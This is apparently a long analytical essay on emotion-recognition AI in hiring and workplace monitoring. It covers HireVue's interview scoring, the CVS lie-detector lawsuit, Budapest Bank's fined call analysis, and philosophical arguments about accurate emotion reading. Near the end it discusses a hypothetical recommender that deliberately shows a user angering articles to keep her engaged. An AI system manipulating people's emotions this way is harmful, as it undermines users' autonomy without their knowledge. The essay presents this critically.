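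The company published an outside audit on the same day. The auditors, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, examined one assessment for early-career candidates and concluded that it worked "as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Kahn reports that they told HireVue to investigate how the system treated different accents. They also found that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, which the software struggled to score and passed to human reviewers.

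EPIC (2021) welcomed the end of facial analysis but objected that HireVue would keep analysing speech, intonation and behaviour. The company has since stopped scoring tone of voice as well, according to its 2025 statement.

Muldoon and Raekstad would probably not say that applicants became freer when HireVue stopped analysing their faces. They argue that a company that voluntarily treats people better still has uncontrolled power over them and has only used it differently. HireVue decided both to start the analysis and to stop it, and applicants had no vote on either decision. The argument seems too harsh if it means that nothing important changed, since applicants no longer had to worry about their facial expressions. But it explains why some people wanted a law against the practice even after the largest vendor had given it up.

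### The CVS lawsuit and a disability complaint

Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job with the American pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021, the month of HireVue's announcement. He recorded a HireVue interview and did not get the job. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *CVS Settles Prospective Employee Lie Detector Lawsuit*, the questions included "what does integrity mean to you?" and what he would do if he saw someone cheating on a test. HR Dive reports that he alleged that software from another company, Affectiva, then analysed his face. HireVue had already removed visual analysis from new assessments, so if he was right, CVS may have been using an older one.

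Massachusetts forbids employers to use lie detectors on applicants and requires them to say so on every application form. Baker sued CVS in April 2023, according to The Boston Globe's *A Milton resident’s lawsuit against CVS raises questions* (2023). He argued that the interview amounted to a lie detector test and that CVS had omitted the notice. In his *Second Amended Complaint*, he says he would not have taken part had he known what the interview was.

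CVS asked the federal court to dismiss the claim about the notice, arguing that individuals could not sue over it and that Baker had suffered no real harm. As New England Biz Law Update (2024) reported in February 2024, Judge Patti Saris refused. JD Supra's *Compliance Check* explains that she recognised an "informational injury", because without the notice Baker could not make an informed choice about whether to be interviewed. The two sides settled confidentially that July, so the court never decided whether software that scores a person's integrity is a lie detector.

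The ruling matters for Danaher's argument because it treats a lack of information as a harm in itself. Baker did not have to show that the software had assessed him wrongly or was the reason he didn't get the job. But the law protected him against hiddenness more than opacity, since a printed notice would have told him about his rights but not about how the software worked.

Later plaintiffs also sued over the notice requirement, as Baker had. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that Baker's lawyers filed two more proposed class actions against retailers within two months of the settlement, and Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) describes a growing number of suits. An employer can violate the notice requirement with an ordinary application form and no AI, so the number of lawsuits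 is weak evidence of how many companies score applicants' honesty.

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a discrimination complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for a deaf Indigenous woman. She had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit and had to take a HireVue interview. She said that Intuit refused her request for human captioning and later advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue denied that Intuit had used its AI scoring in that interview.

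Where an employer uses the scoring, the score depends entirely on an automatic transcript. HireVue reports that its transcription supplier gets fewer than 10% of words wrong on average in American English, with similar results for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. A deaf applicant cannot learn from a large group's average how accurately the software transcribes her own speech, and each wrong word could change her score.

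### What vendors of emotion AI promise employers

HireVue was one of many companies in this market. In *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services*, Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reviewed the websites of 3,195 sellers of personnel software in mid-2021 and found 229 that offered to inform hiring decisions and claimed to infer candidates' emotions or related states. These sellers rarely used terms like "emotion AI". Retorio, a German company, described its product as "behavioral analytics AI" that revealed "soft skills". An applicant who looked up the product before her interview might therefore not learn that it would assess her emotions.

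According to Roemmich and colleagues, the sellers promised to solve three problems for employers: inaccurate hiring decisions, candidates who did not fit the organisation, and inauthentic candidates. ZappyHire advertised a 72% improvement in hiring accuracy. iMocha said it analysed faces and voices to spot "suspicious activity" and infer "emotional intelligence".

Many sellers also called their products objective. Roemmich and colleagues found this usually meant that the software judged every candidate by the same standard, not that its inferences about them were correct. Some of these sellers let employers adjust the standard to suit themselves, which the researchers call "subjective hiring at scale".

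The researchers acknowledge that their study has limits. They looked only at websites in English, and they had to interpret vague marketing, so some of the 229 companies may not have used emotion AI. They studied what companies promised, which may not match what the products did or how employers used them.

*Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, in Scientific American, describes how Airtame, a technology company with about 100 employees, used Retorio's software to assess job candidates. Candidates recorded 60-second answers to two or three questions. The software analysed their faces, voices and words, estimated five personality traits, and gave recruiters a ranked list. The manager who introduced it believed it worked, and showed the reporter a chart in which several recent sales recruits with higher scores for traits such as conscientiousness had performed better.

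That is weak evidence because it covers only a handful of people, all of whom Airtame had hired, so it cannot show how the rejected candidates would have done. Retorio had also trained its software on videos that paid volunteers had labelled with personality traits. At best, such software predicts how a stranger would judge your personality from a minute of video, not what your personality is. Employers may still care about that impression when hiring salespeople.

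### What interview software infers in 2026

HireVue's scored video interviews now rely only on what applicants say. According to its 2025 statement, software transcribes the answer, and a language model converts the transcript into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A statistical model then turns those numbers into a score for one of 19 "competencies", such as adaptability, communication or willingness to learn.

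To train these models, HireVue had about 60 people rate recorded answers on a five-level scale with a written description of what a good answer contains. The software's scores have an average correlation of 0.69 with the raters' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The square of this is 0.48, so the software accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings. HireVue says this result equals or exceeds published results for similar systems. The correlation measures how well the software imitates trained raters, not how well either predicts who will do the job well.

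HireVue also adjusts its models to reduce differences between demographic groups. One of its tests is the American "four-fifths rule", under which, if half of the most successful group passes, at least 40% of every other group should pass too. This test can reveal a model that disadvantages women or older applicants, but it can't show whether a particular applicant was rejected by mistake.

The company still assesses some emotional characteristics. One of its games, Portrait, uses applicants' responses to images and adjectives to measure five personality traits, including emotional stability. Emotional stability is a lasting disposition rather than a feeling someone has during the interview, and psychologists have long used questionnaires to assess it. But an employer that rejects someone for low emotional stability is still judging that person by an inference about their inner life.

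Applicants know more than they did in 2019. HireVue says they see an explanation of the AI before they start and can refuse to be scored by it, in which case a recruiter rates the same interview using the same scale. They may also receive a report on how they did, although the employer can switch this off. HireVue can estimate which parts of an answer mattered by deleting a phrase and seeing how the score changes, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. For adaptability, the phrase "handle change very easily" turned out to be important. An applicant who heard this might learn to say the phrase without becoming any more adaptable.

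HireVue's statement also says that the employer makes the final decision, so an applicant who wants to challenge it must go to the employer. This is reasonable for the decision itself, but the employer did not build the model and may be unable to explain a low score. HireVue recommends showing recruiters broad bands such as "top", "middle" and "bottom" instead of exact scores. A recruiter with 2,000 applications and time to watch 50 interviews may never watch one from the bottom band, even though she formally decides every case.

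Language models now conduct interviews as well as score them. HireVue (2026) announced in March that it had bought the technology of Hireguide, a company that makes AI agents for hiring. By June it was promoting a voice-based AI Interviewer (The Agile Brand Guide, *Hirevue AI Interviewer Sets New Standard with Hiring AI*, 2026). The software talks with each applicant at any hour, and it can score the answers and rank applicants for recruiters to review. Zoom sells a similar product, which asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers by the employer's criteria.

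These companies say that they assess skills, and their descriptions of the new interviewers do not mention reading emotions from the voice. But HireVue's assurance that it ignores tone predates its voice interviewer, so applicants would need a new assurance that covers it. Language models can also infer attitudes from words alone. If an employer's criteria include "enthusiasm" or "resilience", a model that reads only the transcript will still be judging the applicant's feelings or character.

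An AI can interview applicants without evaluating them. *Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring, retention in customer service jobs* describes an experiment in the Philippines in which some applicants spoke to a recruiter, some spoke to a language model called Anna, and others could choose. Human recruiters then assessed the recordings and transcripts and made every hiring decision. The improvement in hiring and retention therefore supports using AI to ask the questions, but is much weaker evidence for letting it score the answers.

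Language models that score candidates can also write reasons for the scores. *Agentic AI for Human Resources*, by Yuksel, Anees and colleagues, presents a system that sets criteria for a particular job, applies them to CVs and interview transcripts, and writes a detailed report on each candidate. If the employer shared the report, an applicant could dispute it far more easily than a list of 768 numbers. She could point out that she did describe resolving a conflict at work and that the report had missed it. But a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with the score, much as people do when asked to explain a hunch. To check whether the stated reason affected the score, the employer would have to correct the mistake, run the assessment again and see whether the score changed.

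## Emotion monitoring of employees: the Budapest Bank case

Budapest Bank used software that estimated the emotions of callers to its customer service line and of the employees who answered. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

A job applicant may face scoring software for half an hour, while a call centre employee can face it on every call and would have to give up her wages to avoid it. But her employer has a better reason to listen to her, since it is responsible for what she tells its customers.

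### What the software did

The bank introduced the software on 26 May 2017, according to NAIH's *Annual report 2023*. The bank recorded all its customer service calls, and the software analysed the new recordings every night, according to the authority's English summary in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's privacy regulators.) The software searched for words on a fixed list and estimated the speaker's emotional state. It also detected silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of their speech, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

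The software then ranked the calls by how likely the customer was to be dissatisfied or angry. Senior employees reviewed the ranking and decided whom customer service should ring back. They could replay a call in the software for 45 days.

Suppose a customer phones because the bank has charged her the same fee twice. She talks fast, interrupts and uses the word "complaint", so her call ranks near the top that night. The next day an employee listens to it and arranges for someone to call her back. A man who shouts because he is hard of hearing might rank just as high. A customer who politely reports the same double charge might rank so low that nobody reviews his call.

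In Danaher's terms there was a human in the loop, because an employee had to choose a call before the bank rang anyone. But the ranking influenced which calls employees considered, much as a score band influences which job interviews a recruiter watches.

The bank also used the results to rate its customer service staff, according to NAIH's *Annual report 2021*. Rating staff fairly is harder than choosing fairly which customers to ring back. An employee who deals with blocked cards will hear more angry people than one who deals with changes of address, and she may sound more strained herself. If the bank compared their scores directly, it would partly be rating them on the calls they happened to get.

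### What the bank told customers and staff

The bank did not tell customers at the start of a call that it would analyse their voices and evaluate their emotions, or that someone might ring them back as a result. Its privacy notice described its use of calls in general terms. The notice mentioned quality control and preventing complaints, but left out two of the bank's other aims, keeping customers and making staff more efficient.

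The bank knew about this gap. Technology's Legal Edge, a DLA Piper blog, reports that the bank's own statements showed it had for years not given people proper notice or a chance to object, because it had decided that it could not. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank's reason was that an explanation would make the introductions to calls too long. Telling a caller that software will estimate her mood takes only a few seconds, though a full account of her legal rights would take a while to read out.

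The published accounts give less detail about what employees knew. Lewis Silkin says the bank analysed their voices to measure performance without any system of protections for them. The authority later ordered the bank to tell employees the criteria it used to assess them and the possible consequences.

NAIH discovered the practice during a separate case and opened its own investigation in 2021. Its later account mentions that the bank could not give one complainant even basic information. Customers who had not complained would have had little reason to suspect anything, since a call from the bank about a recent problem looks like ordinary good service.

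### The bank's defence

The bank said the software worked in a closed system and stored nothing that could identify an individual. It also said that senior staff picked calls at random from the list the software proposed, and that they needed the caller's identity only to deal with the complaint. The bank wanted to resolve problems before customers complained, shorten calls, reduce incorrect transactions and help staff work efficiently.

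The bank's legal defence relied on "legitimate interests", one of the grounds on which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation use personal data without consent. The organisation must have a legitimate aim, must need the data to achieve it, and must check that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim. The bank said its interests were keeping customers and improving internal efficiency.

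These are ordinary business aims, and customers benefit when the bank fixes their problems without waiting for a complaint. NAIH objected to how the bank had weighed these aims against everyone else's interests, not to the aims themselves.

### Why the authority rejected it

NAIH first dealt with the claim that the data was anonymous. The software stored employees' names and linked each emotional result to a call identifier and a telephone number, which the bank could trace to a customer. The authority cited an earlier EU judgment on when data counts as personal. Patrick Breyer, who later sued over iBorderCtrl, had brought that case over websites that recorded visitors' IP addresses.

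The authority considered the emotional data sensitive but did not place it in the GDPR's "special categories", which include health data and are subject to stricter rules. It therefore found against the bank under the rules that apply to all personal data.

The bank lost mainly because its balancing test was invalid. It had mixed up separate purposes, such as keeping angry customers and grading the employees who spoke to them, even though grading affects people who depend on the bank for their income. It also had not properly examined alternatives. It could have looked for dissatisfied customers with keywords alone, or asked callers afterwards whether it had solved their problem. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the bank's test established only that the analysis was necessary for its purposes, and left out proportionality and the interests of the people it analysed.

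People could not protect their own interests either. The bank gave them no information and no way to object, so they could not exercise their rights in practice. *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS, explains that people need to know beforehand when an analysis is quick and happens only once. A right to object afterwards is useless because the analysis can no longer be prevented.

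The bank's own impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for dangerous uses of data, had concluded that the analysis posed a high risk and could be used to profile and score people. But it proposed no measures that would have reduced the risk in practice.

DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) reports that the authority also stressed how poorly the software predicted customers' emotions. If the software cannot measure dissatisfaction, it does little to help the bank find dissatisfied customers, so its benefits can hardly outweigh the intrusion. The authority thought emotion analysis could be acceptable only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some kinds of patient treatment.

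Even if the software had measured every caller's anger correctly, most of the violations would have remained, because the bank would still have kept the analysis from its customers and denied them a chance to object. In Danaher's terms, NAIH mostly punished hiddenness, which was a much simpler problem than the software's complexity. The authority also criticised the technology on grounds close to Danaher's, saying that the way artificial intelligence works makes its results difficult to confirm and that they may be biased.

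Commentators disagree about how far the decision went. Lewis Silkin read it as finding that the bank had made automated decisions, because the software influenced the employees who chose whom to call. The authority's later account says it could not establish that the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions applied. Technology's Legal Edge reports that only freely given, informed consent could justify this kind of emotion analysis, while CMS says the authority only hinted at this. Consent would suit customers better than staff, because a customer who refuses can still have her call answered, while an employee may worry about what her manager will think if she refuses.

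### The fine and what followed

NAIH ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and to give people proper information and a way to object. The bank also had to limit its use of employees' data to what was necessary and carry out a separate balancing test for employees, taking account of their dependence on their employer.

The bank challenged the decision in court. The Metropolitan Court of Budapest dismissed the whole case on 9 March 2023, agreeing with the authority on both the facts and the law. Hungary's supreme court, the Curia, refused to review the judgment.

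This was still the largest GDPR fine in Hungary in May 2026, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026). The fines NAIH imposed in 2025 totalled about 98 million forints, well under half as much. NAIH has since reviewed how banks use AI, including where their training data comes from and how they check accuracy. CMS stresses that NAIH did not find AI unlawful in itself, so a bank could still search its recordings for keywords if it met the GDPR's conditions.

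The order helped the people on the phone more than the fine did. If the bank had only been fined, it might have added a sentence to its recorded greeting and kept monitoring emotions.

### What inventors propose to do with workers' emotions

Budapest Bank used its results for a fairly modest purpose, at least where customers were concerned, but other designs go much further. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, analysed 86 patent applications for workplace systems and recorded what data each system would collect, what it would infer and what would happen as a result.

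The proposed systems would collect data broadly. They were presented as revealing workers' inner states as well as their outward expressions, so a system might report that a worker is stressed when it has measured only her voice or face. The systems would then act on the result or prompt a manager to act, and many of these actions would affect someone's job and livelihood. Boyd and Andalibi found that the designs frequently violated existing ethical guidelines for emotion recognition.

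A patent application shows what an inventor wants to protect, and inventors have a reason to describe as many uses as possible. Many of these systems may never be built, so the study does not show how many workers are subject to them. It is better evidence of what developers consider a reasonable use of the technology. They were writing for patent examiners, so they had less reason to be reassuring than in marketing material.

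Boyd and Andalibi also worry that a mistaken inference may go unnoticed. If software wrongly reports that a machine has overheated, a technician can check with a thermometer. A manager has no comparable way to check a report that an employee is disengaged, and the employee's denial may sound like more evidence of a bad attitude.

### Experiments on human and algorithmic monitoring

A defender of such systems could point out that supervisors have always listened to calls and judged their staff's tone. If employees dislike all monitoring, software gives them no new reason to object. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, tested whether people react differently to monitoring by AI and by humans. Their four experiments studied AI monitoring in general and did not isolate emotion recognition.

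They expected people to feel less free under an algorithm for two reasons. People tend to think algorithms ignore context and to overestimate how well other people understand their intentions. Someone who pauses to think may trust a supervisor to see that she is thinking but expect software to record that she has stopped working.

In the first experiment, 107 American adults each described a time when a person had monitored and evaluated them and a time when AI had. They reported a weaker sense of autonomy under AI (2.81 on a seven-point scale, against 3.32) and a stronger desire to resist, for example by criticising the monitoring or trying to game it (3.54 against 2.93). Both resistance scores are below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not feel a strong urge to resist either kind of monitoring. Participants were also comparing different events, and the ones involving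 AI may have been more unpleasant in other ways.

The second experiment removed that problem. Schlund and Zitek asked 157 students to think up themes for a theme park in groups over Zoom. Half believed a research assistant was monitoring them, and the other half saw a participant called "AI Technology Feed", which was just a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to invent attractions for the park.

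Students who believed AI was monitoring them thought of 27% fewer attractions on average than the others (6.07 compared with 8.37). When the researchers asked for feedback on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the other group. One student complained that the AI wasn't very accurate, though the AI's message did not depend on anything the group had done.

The two conditions differed in more than the identity of the monitor. The research assistant spoke to the students and left the room between visits, while the AI account sent written messages and stayed throughout. In the third experiment, with 117 participants, both monitors were silent accounts that stayed in the room and sent the same written message. The gap shrank but remained. The AI group thought of an average of 6.18 attractions, 20% fewer than the other group's 7.74, and rated their autonomy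 at 3.91, compared with 4.61. Seven of the 60 people in the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with none of the 57 in the other group.

Schlund and Zitek treat the lower output as a form of resistance, since it followed a request from the monitor for more ideas. It could also be a sign of stress, as one student said the AI's message made the task more stressful and less creative. In the third experiment, the loss of autonomy statistically explained the extra criticism but not the drop in performance, so deliberate resistance is a less convincing explanation for the drop. Either way, the result is bad for an employer if it lasts, but these sessions took only minutes, and people may get used to software that monitors them for years.

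The fourth experiment resembles the Budapest case most closely. Its 814 participants, all American adults, imagined selling products by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their recorded calls. Depending on the group, either a person or an algorithm did the analysis, and the company used it either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback to help them develop.

| Purpose | Analysed by | Autonomy (1–7) | Intention to quit (1–7) |
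|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation | Person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Development | Algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Development | Person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people felt less autonomous under the algorithm than under a person. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, but that difference could plausibly be due to chance. When the purpose was development, the algorithm's disadvantage disappeared. The purpose mattered more than whether an algorithm or a person listened. Under the algorithm, changing the purpose from evaluation to development raised felt autonomy by 0.69 points, about twice the gap between algorithm and person when the purpose was evaluation.

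An employer could respond to this by simply calling its monitoring "developmental", but that would work only as long as employees believed it. They would have good reason to stop if the same scores appeared in their annual reviews. Budapest Bank used one analysis both to find unhappy customers and to rate staff, and NAIH objected that the bank had blurred its purposes. An employer's promise to use monitoring for development is more credible when a rule holds it to the purpose it has announced.

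### Safety and wellbeing

Employers have better arguments for such monitoring than efficiency. Software that detects exhaustion in a lorry driver could prevent a fatal crash, and a false alarm may mean only a short break. It could also detect distress in someone who answers emergency calls and prompt a colleague to relieve her. People also hide stress from their managers, sometimes until they become ill, so an employer that waits for them to ask for help may act too late.

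Workers recognise some of these benefits. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), in *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, analysed written answers from 395 American adults about the possible benefits and risks of such systems. Some thought an employer might use the technology to support their wellbeing, improve their working environment or reduce bias. But respondents saw many more risks, including harm to their wellbeing and working environment, the loss of their jobs, and stigma against people with mental health conditions.

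Whether the benefits appear depends largely on who receives the result. Suppose a call centre employee, and nobody else, gets a message from software that her voice has sounded strained since lunch. She can take a break, ignore the message or decide that the software is wrong. If her manager gets the same message, he may offer her a break, but he may also remember the message when he chooses whom to promote. The employee then has a reason to hide her stress, which makes the software less effective at protecting her.

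The argument from safety is therefore strongest when a mistake could kill someone, the software measures something closely connected to the danger, and the employer cannot use the result for anything else. It gives little support to rating the tone of employees who answer questions about bank fees. The argument from wellbeing also depends on accuracy, because an employer that trusts an inaccurate stress detector may overlook employees who sound calm but are close to collapse.

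### Masking

The most obvious way for workers to resist is to control what the software can detect. Some already do something similar in jobs without such software. In 1983 the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term "emotional labour" for managing one's feelings for a wage, as flight attendants do when they stay friendly to rude passengers. A human supervisor checks this only now and then, but software can check it all day, including between calls if the microphone stays on.

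Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 American workers about systems that monitor employees' emotions. The participants saw these systems as a deep violation of their privacy. The researchers concluded that emotion AI could force workers to meet their employer's emotional expectations, and that workers might also perform emotions to keep their real ones private. The interviews show how these workers reason about the technology, but 15 are too few to establish how common that reasoning is.

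Students have behaved similarly in exams monitored by software. Schlund and Zitek quote one who tried to become "like a mannequin" during tests because she feared that the software would misinterpret her innocent movements.

Masking does protect some privacy, since a worker who sounds cheerful while grieving keeps her grief from her employer. But she also gives the employer the cheerful voice it wanted, so her resistance looks like obedience from the outside. She has to keep it up for a whole shift, which is harder for people who are tired, ill or speaking a second language. The employer does not bear this strain and may not notice it.

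Masking could also strengthen the system. If scores rise after an employer introduces the software, a manager may conclude that it has improved morale. If the vendor then trains the next version on highly rated calls, forced cheerfulness becomes part of the standard. An ordinary tired voice would score worse than before, so employees who had never masked their feelings would have to start.

If everyone learned to sound equally pleased, the scores would no longer distinguish one employee from another, and the employer might instead stop paying for them. But nearly everyone would have to mask their feelings equally well, and the manager, who might prefer to believe that the team was happy, would have to recognise the uniform scores as a failure of the monitoring.

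### Refusing the job

Some of Corvite and colleagues' respondents expected to refuse such monitoring, for instance by quitting, while others expected to conform and perform the right emotions. They were predicting how they would act in a situation most of them had probably never faced, and people quit less often than they say they will. The call centre experiment has the same weakness, since resigning from an imaginary job has no real consequences.

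Refusal puts more pressure on an employer than masking does, because the employer can see it. An employer can replace a few people who turn down monitored jobs, but if enough do, it must raise pay or give up the monitoring. As with job interviews, the freedom to leave helps only people who have a better option. People with savings or scarce skills can refuse most easily, and they are often not the ones employers monitor most closely.

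Attitudes also vary between groups, which makes a general refusal less likely. Mantello, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Bosses without a heart*, surveyed 1,015 future job-seekers from 48 countries. East Asian respondents were more likely than Western ones to trust automated management that uses emotional AI. The researchers warn that, without regulation, the tools may increase stress and anxiety among people disadvantaged by ethnicity, gender or income. The survey can't establish these effects, because respondents were describing their expectations of work. But if trust differs this much, an employer that loses some applicants over emotion monitoring may find others who don't mind it.

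People can mask their emotions or refuse monitoring only if they know about it. Budapest Bank's customers could not have spoken more calmly to avoid a ranking they had never heard of, or changed banks because of it. Students who knew about automated exam monitoring and objected to it organised protests and brought lawsuits, according to Schlund and Zitek. The Hungarian bank stopped analysing emotions after a regulator with the power to question it discovered the practice and ordered it to stop.

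## Whether accurate emotion recognition would be legitimate

Many objections to the systems in the earlier cases depend on the systems' mistakes. Most of the travellers iBorderCtrl flagged would probably have been honest, and the Hungarian authority thought Budapest Bank's software predicted emotions poorly. A developer could answer such objections by building a more accurate system. In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, the philosopher Alexandra Prégent (2026) asks what would be wrong with a system that reliably inferred people's inner feelings in real time. This "ideal" system combines signals from the face, voice, behaviour and body, and adjusts for differences between individuals and cultures. She argues that accuracy would not make such a system legitimate and could even be a reason to restrict it.

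### How well machines recognise emotion

The first widely sold systems analysed faces, and their developers relied on a simplified version of Ekman's theory of basic emotions. Prégent (2026) explains in her doctoral thesis, *Emotional privacy*, that these developers often trained the software on still close-ups of people pretending to feel an emotion. Even a genuine expression can mislead without its context. Barrett's example is a close-up of Serena Williams celebrating her victory at the 2008 US Open, in which her tightly shut eyes and wide-open mouth make her look terrified.

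In an extensive 2019 review of research on facial expressions, Barrett and four colleagues concluded that when faces do express emotions, the movements are "considerably more variable and dependent on context" than the theory allows. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* cites a meta-analysis in which more than 75% of spontaneous expressions of the six basic emotions did not follow the expected pattern. People typically classify spontaneous expressions correctly 15% to 65% of the time, and software 50% to 70%, so software can do as well as a human observer and still be wrong very often.

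The mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs, and both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players who smiled just as much. Microsoft's program rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, though this gap disappeared as their smiles widened. An employer or police force that treated such anger ratings as a warning sign would carry the bias into its decisions.

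Newer systems combine several signals. *MER 2026* (2026) describes the fourth edition of an emotion recognition competition, which includes a task based on physiological measurements. In *From Surface to Depth*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared models on recordings whose emotion labels people had checked. Their own specialised model chose the right label 71.4% of the time. Qwen3-Omni, the best of the other models, scored 63.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, which received the video and transcript but no sound, scored 51.6%.

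Real recordings are often worse than the ones in such tests. Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, assembled 2,000 video clips and degraded or removed the face, picture or sound in many of them. The best of seven general models scored 46.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed emotions and false alarms. When facial details were already unclear, removing the sound cut that model's score from 49.8 to 37.3. Several of the seven were small, and neither study included the strongest models available by late 2026, so both may understate what is possible.

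Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six language models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people. But these tests largely ask about situations described in words, so they measure knowledge about emotions more than the ability to read a particular person. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* reports that the best of three models was better than people at recognising positive emotions from bodily gestures (85% to 76%) but worse at recognising negative ones (59% to 77%). That is a serious weakness for security screening, which mostly looks for fear or hostility.

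### Agreement with onlookers and knowledge of feelings

Most of these scores measure agreement with onlookers' labels. Researchers can instead compare a model's answers with people's own reports of what they felt.

The difference can be large. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on onlookers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on other recordings, including 273 unacted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. The table gives the results for a model that analysed the speakers' voices. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

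| Scale | Agreement with onlookers | Agreement with the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Calm to excited | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Unpleasant to pleasant | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The onlookers rated short segments while the speakers rated whole monologues, which may explain part of the gap. But the onlookers' ratings of how excited the speakers were also failed to match the speakers' own, so a model that learned to imitate onlookers had little chance of doing better. The models did far better when the speaker was talking about something personally important. One language model reached 0.8 for pleasantness on the monologues that seemed most significant to the speaker, while scores for the least significant were close to zero.

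Facial analysis shows a similar pattern. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, a program's pleasantness scores correlated with people's reports at 0.46 in one group and 0.87 in another, but its arousal scores did not correlate significantly in either. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* found that positive facial expressions tracked people's reports of joy, but negative expressions did not track reports of sadness.

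Existing systems therefore detect some information about feelings, though much less than an ideal system would need. Prégent's thought experiment requires only that they might improve. It does not depend on Ekman being right about universal expressions, because an ideal system could learn each person's own patterns, including bodily changes that no human observer can see, as long as broad states such as anger and sadness are regular enough to infer.

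### Apology and reassurance

People often smile or frown without meaning to, but they also do it deliberately, as when a mother smiles to encourage a toddler to take a few more steps. Prégent argues that deliberate expressions help people cooperate, trust one another and repair relationships. These expressions can do this because other people can interpret them fairly well, but not perfectly. An observer has to consider the situation, and she can ask a question or change her mind. Prégent calls this "epistemic friction".

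Suppose a man apologises to a friend he has let down. He knows he was wrong and intends to do better, but he is still irritated. He lowers his gaze and softens his voice to show that he accepts responsibility. If the friend's emotion-recognition glasses displayed "irritation", the apology might fail even though he meant it. According to Prégent, the apology's sincerity depends mainly on whether he stands by it and acts on it over time, and much less on whether he feels guilty at that moment. Many expressions are aspirational in this way. People forgive while they are still resentful, for example, and forgiving commits them to getting over it.

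Her other main example is reassurance. A worried doctor may speak calmly to a frightened patient, and her calm voice is part of the care she gives. A screen that showed the patient the doctor's racing pulse would destroy the effect of her voice.

The reassurance example supports Prégent's conclusion better than the apology does. The friend is wrong to treat irritation as proof of insincerity, and people might learn to avoid that mistake once they saw how often good apologies come with mixed feelings. The doctor really is worried, and her reassurance works because the patient can't see her worry. Accurate emotion recognition would undermine that reassurance even if the patient interpreted the result correctly, though some patients would rather know.

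Prégent considers the objection that customs would adapt, as norms of privacy have adapted to other technologies. She replies that the new customs would not provide the same goods, because people could no longer take responsibility for a stance before their feelings matched it. Her reply is convincing if people treat emotion readings as conclusive, and less so if they treat them as one more piece of evidence. Prégent expects institutions to treat them as conclusive, and she calls the result "affective determinism". For example, a school might judge a teacher for having felt irritated by a pupil and ignore how well she had hidden it.

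Prégent does not test this prediction about how institutions would behave, but it explains why greater accuracy could be a reason for restraint. People can dismiss a device that is often wrong, but a reliable one gives them a reason to trust it over the person in front of them. She would therefore limit real-time readings in personal relationships and in roles such as teaching and nursing, and keep them out of performance reviews, disciplinary procedures and judgements of sincerity.

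### Systems that know too much

An accurate system could also influence the person it reads. The philosopher Lydia Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, argues that systems which misread emotions know too little about people, but that fixing this problem may create systems that know too much. Her argument runs as follows:

- Well-designed AI systems can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour.
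- Emotions influence how people examine their own motives and decide what to do.
- AI systems can therefore interfere with those decisions.
- The ability to make decisions in this way is what justifies calling someone autonomous, so AI systems can restrict people's autonomy.

She imagines a platform whose recommendation software is meant to keep users on the site. The software learns that one user stays longer when she is angry and that articles on a certain subject anger her, so it shows her another one. This differs from ordinary influence. If you have told a friend that you want to run more often and she invites you for a run, you know her reason and share her aim. The user does not know why she is seeing the article. Farina adds that carelessness about the effect can be enough for manipulation, even without bad intentions.

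The platform may not need to recognise emotions, since its software could learn which articles keep this user on the site without classifying her as angry. Farina's argument therefore also covers many systems that do not read emotions, although an accurate emotion reader would let the platform check that the article had worked.

Disclosure has opposite effects in the two arguments. Telling the user why she sees the article would make it harder to manipulate her. In Prégent's example, telling the patient what the doctor feels causes the harm.

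### Who decides what an emotion means

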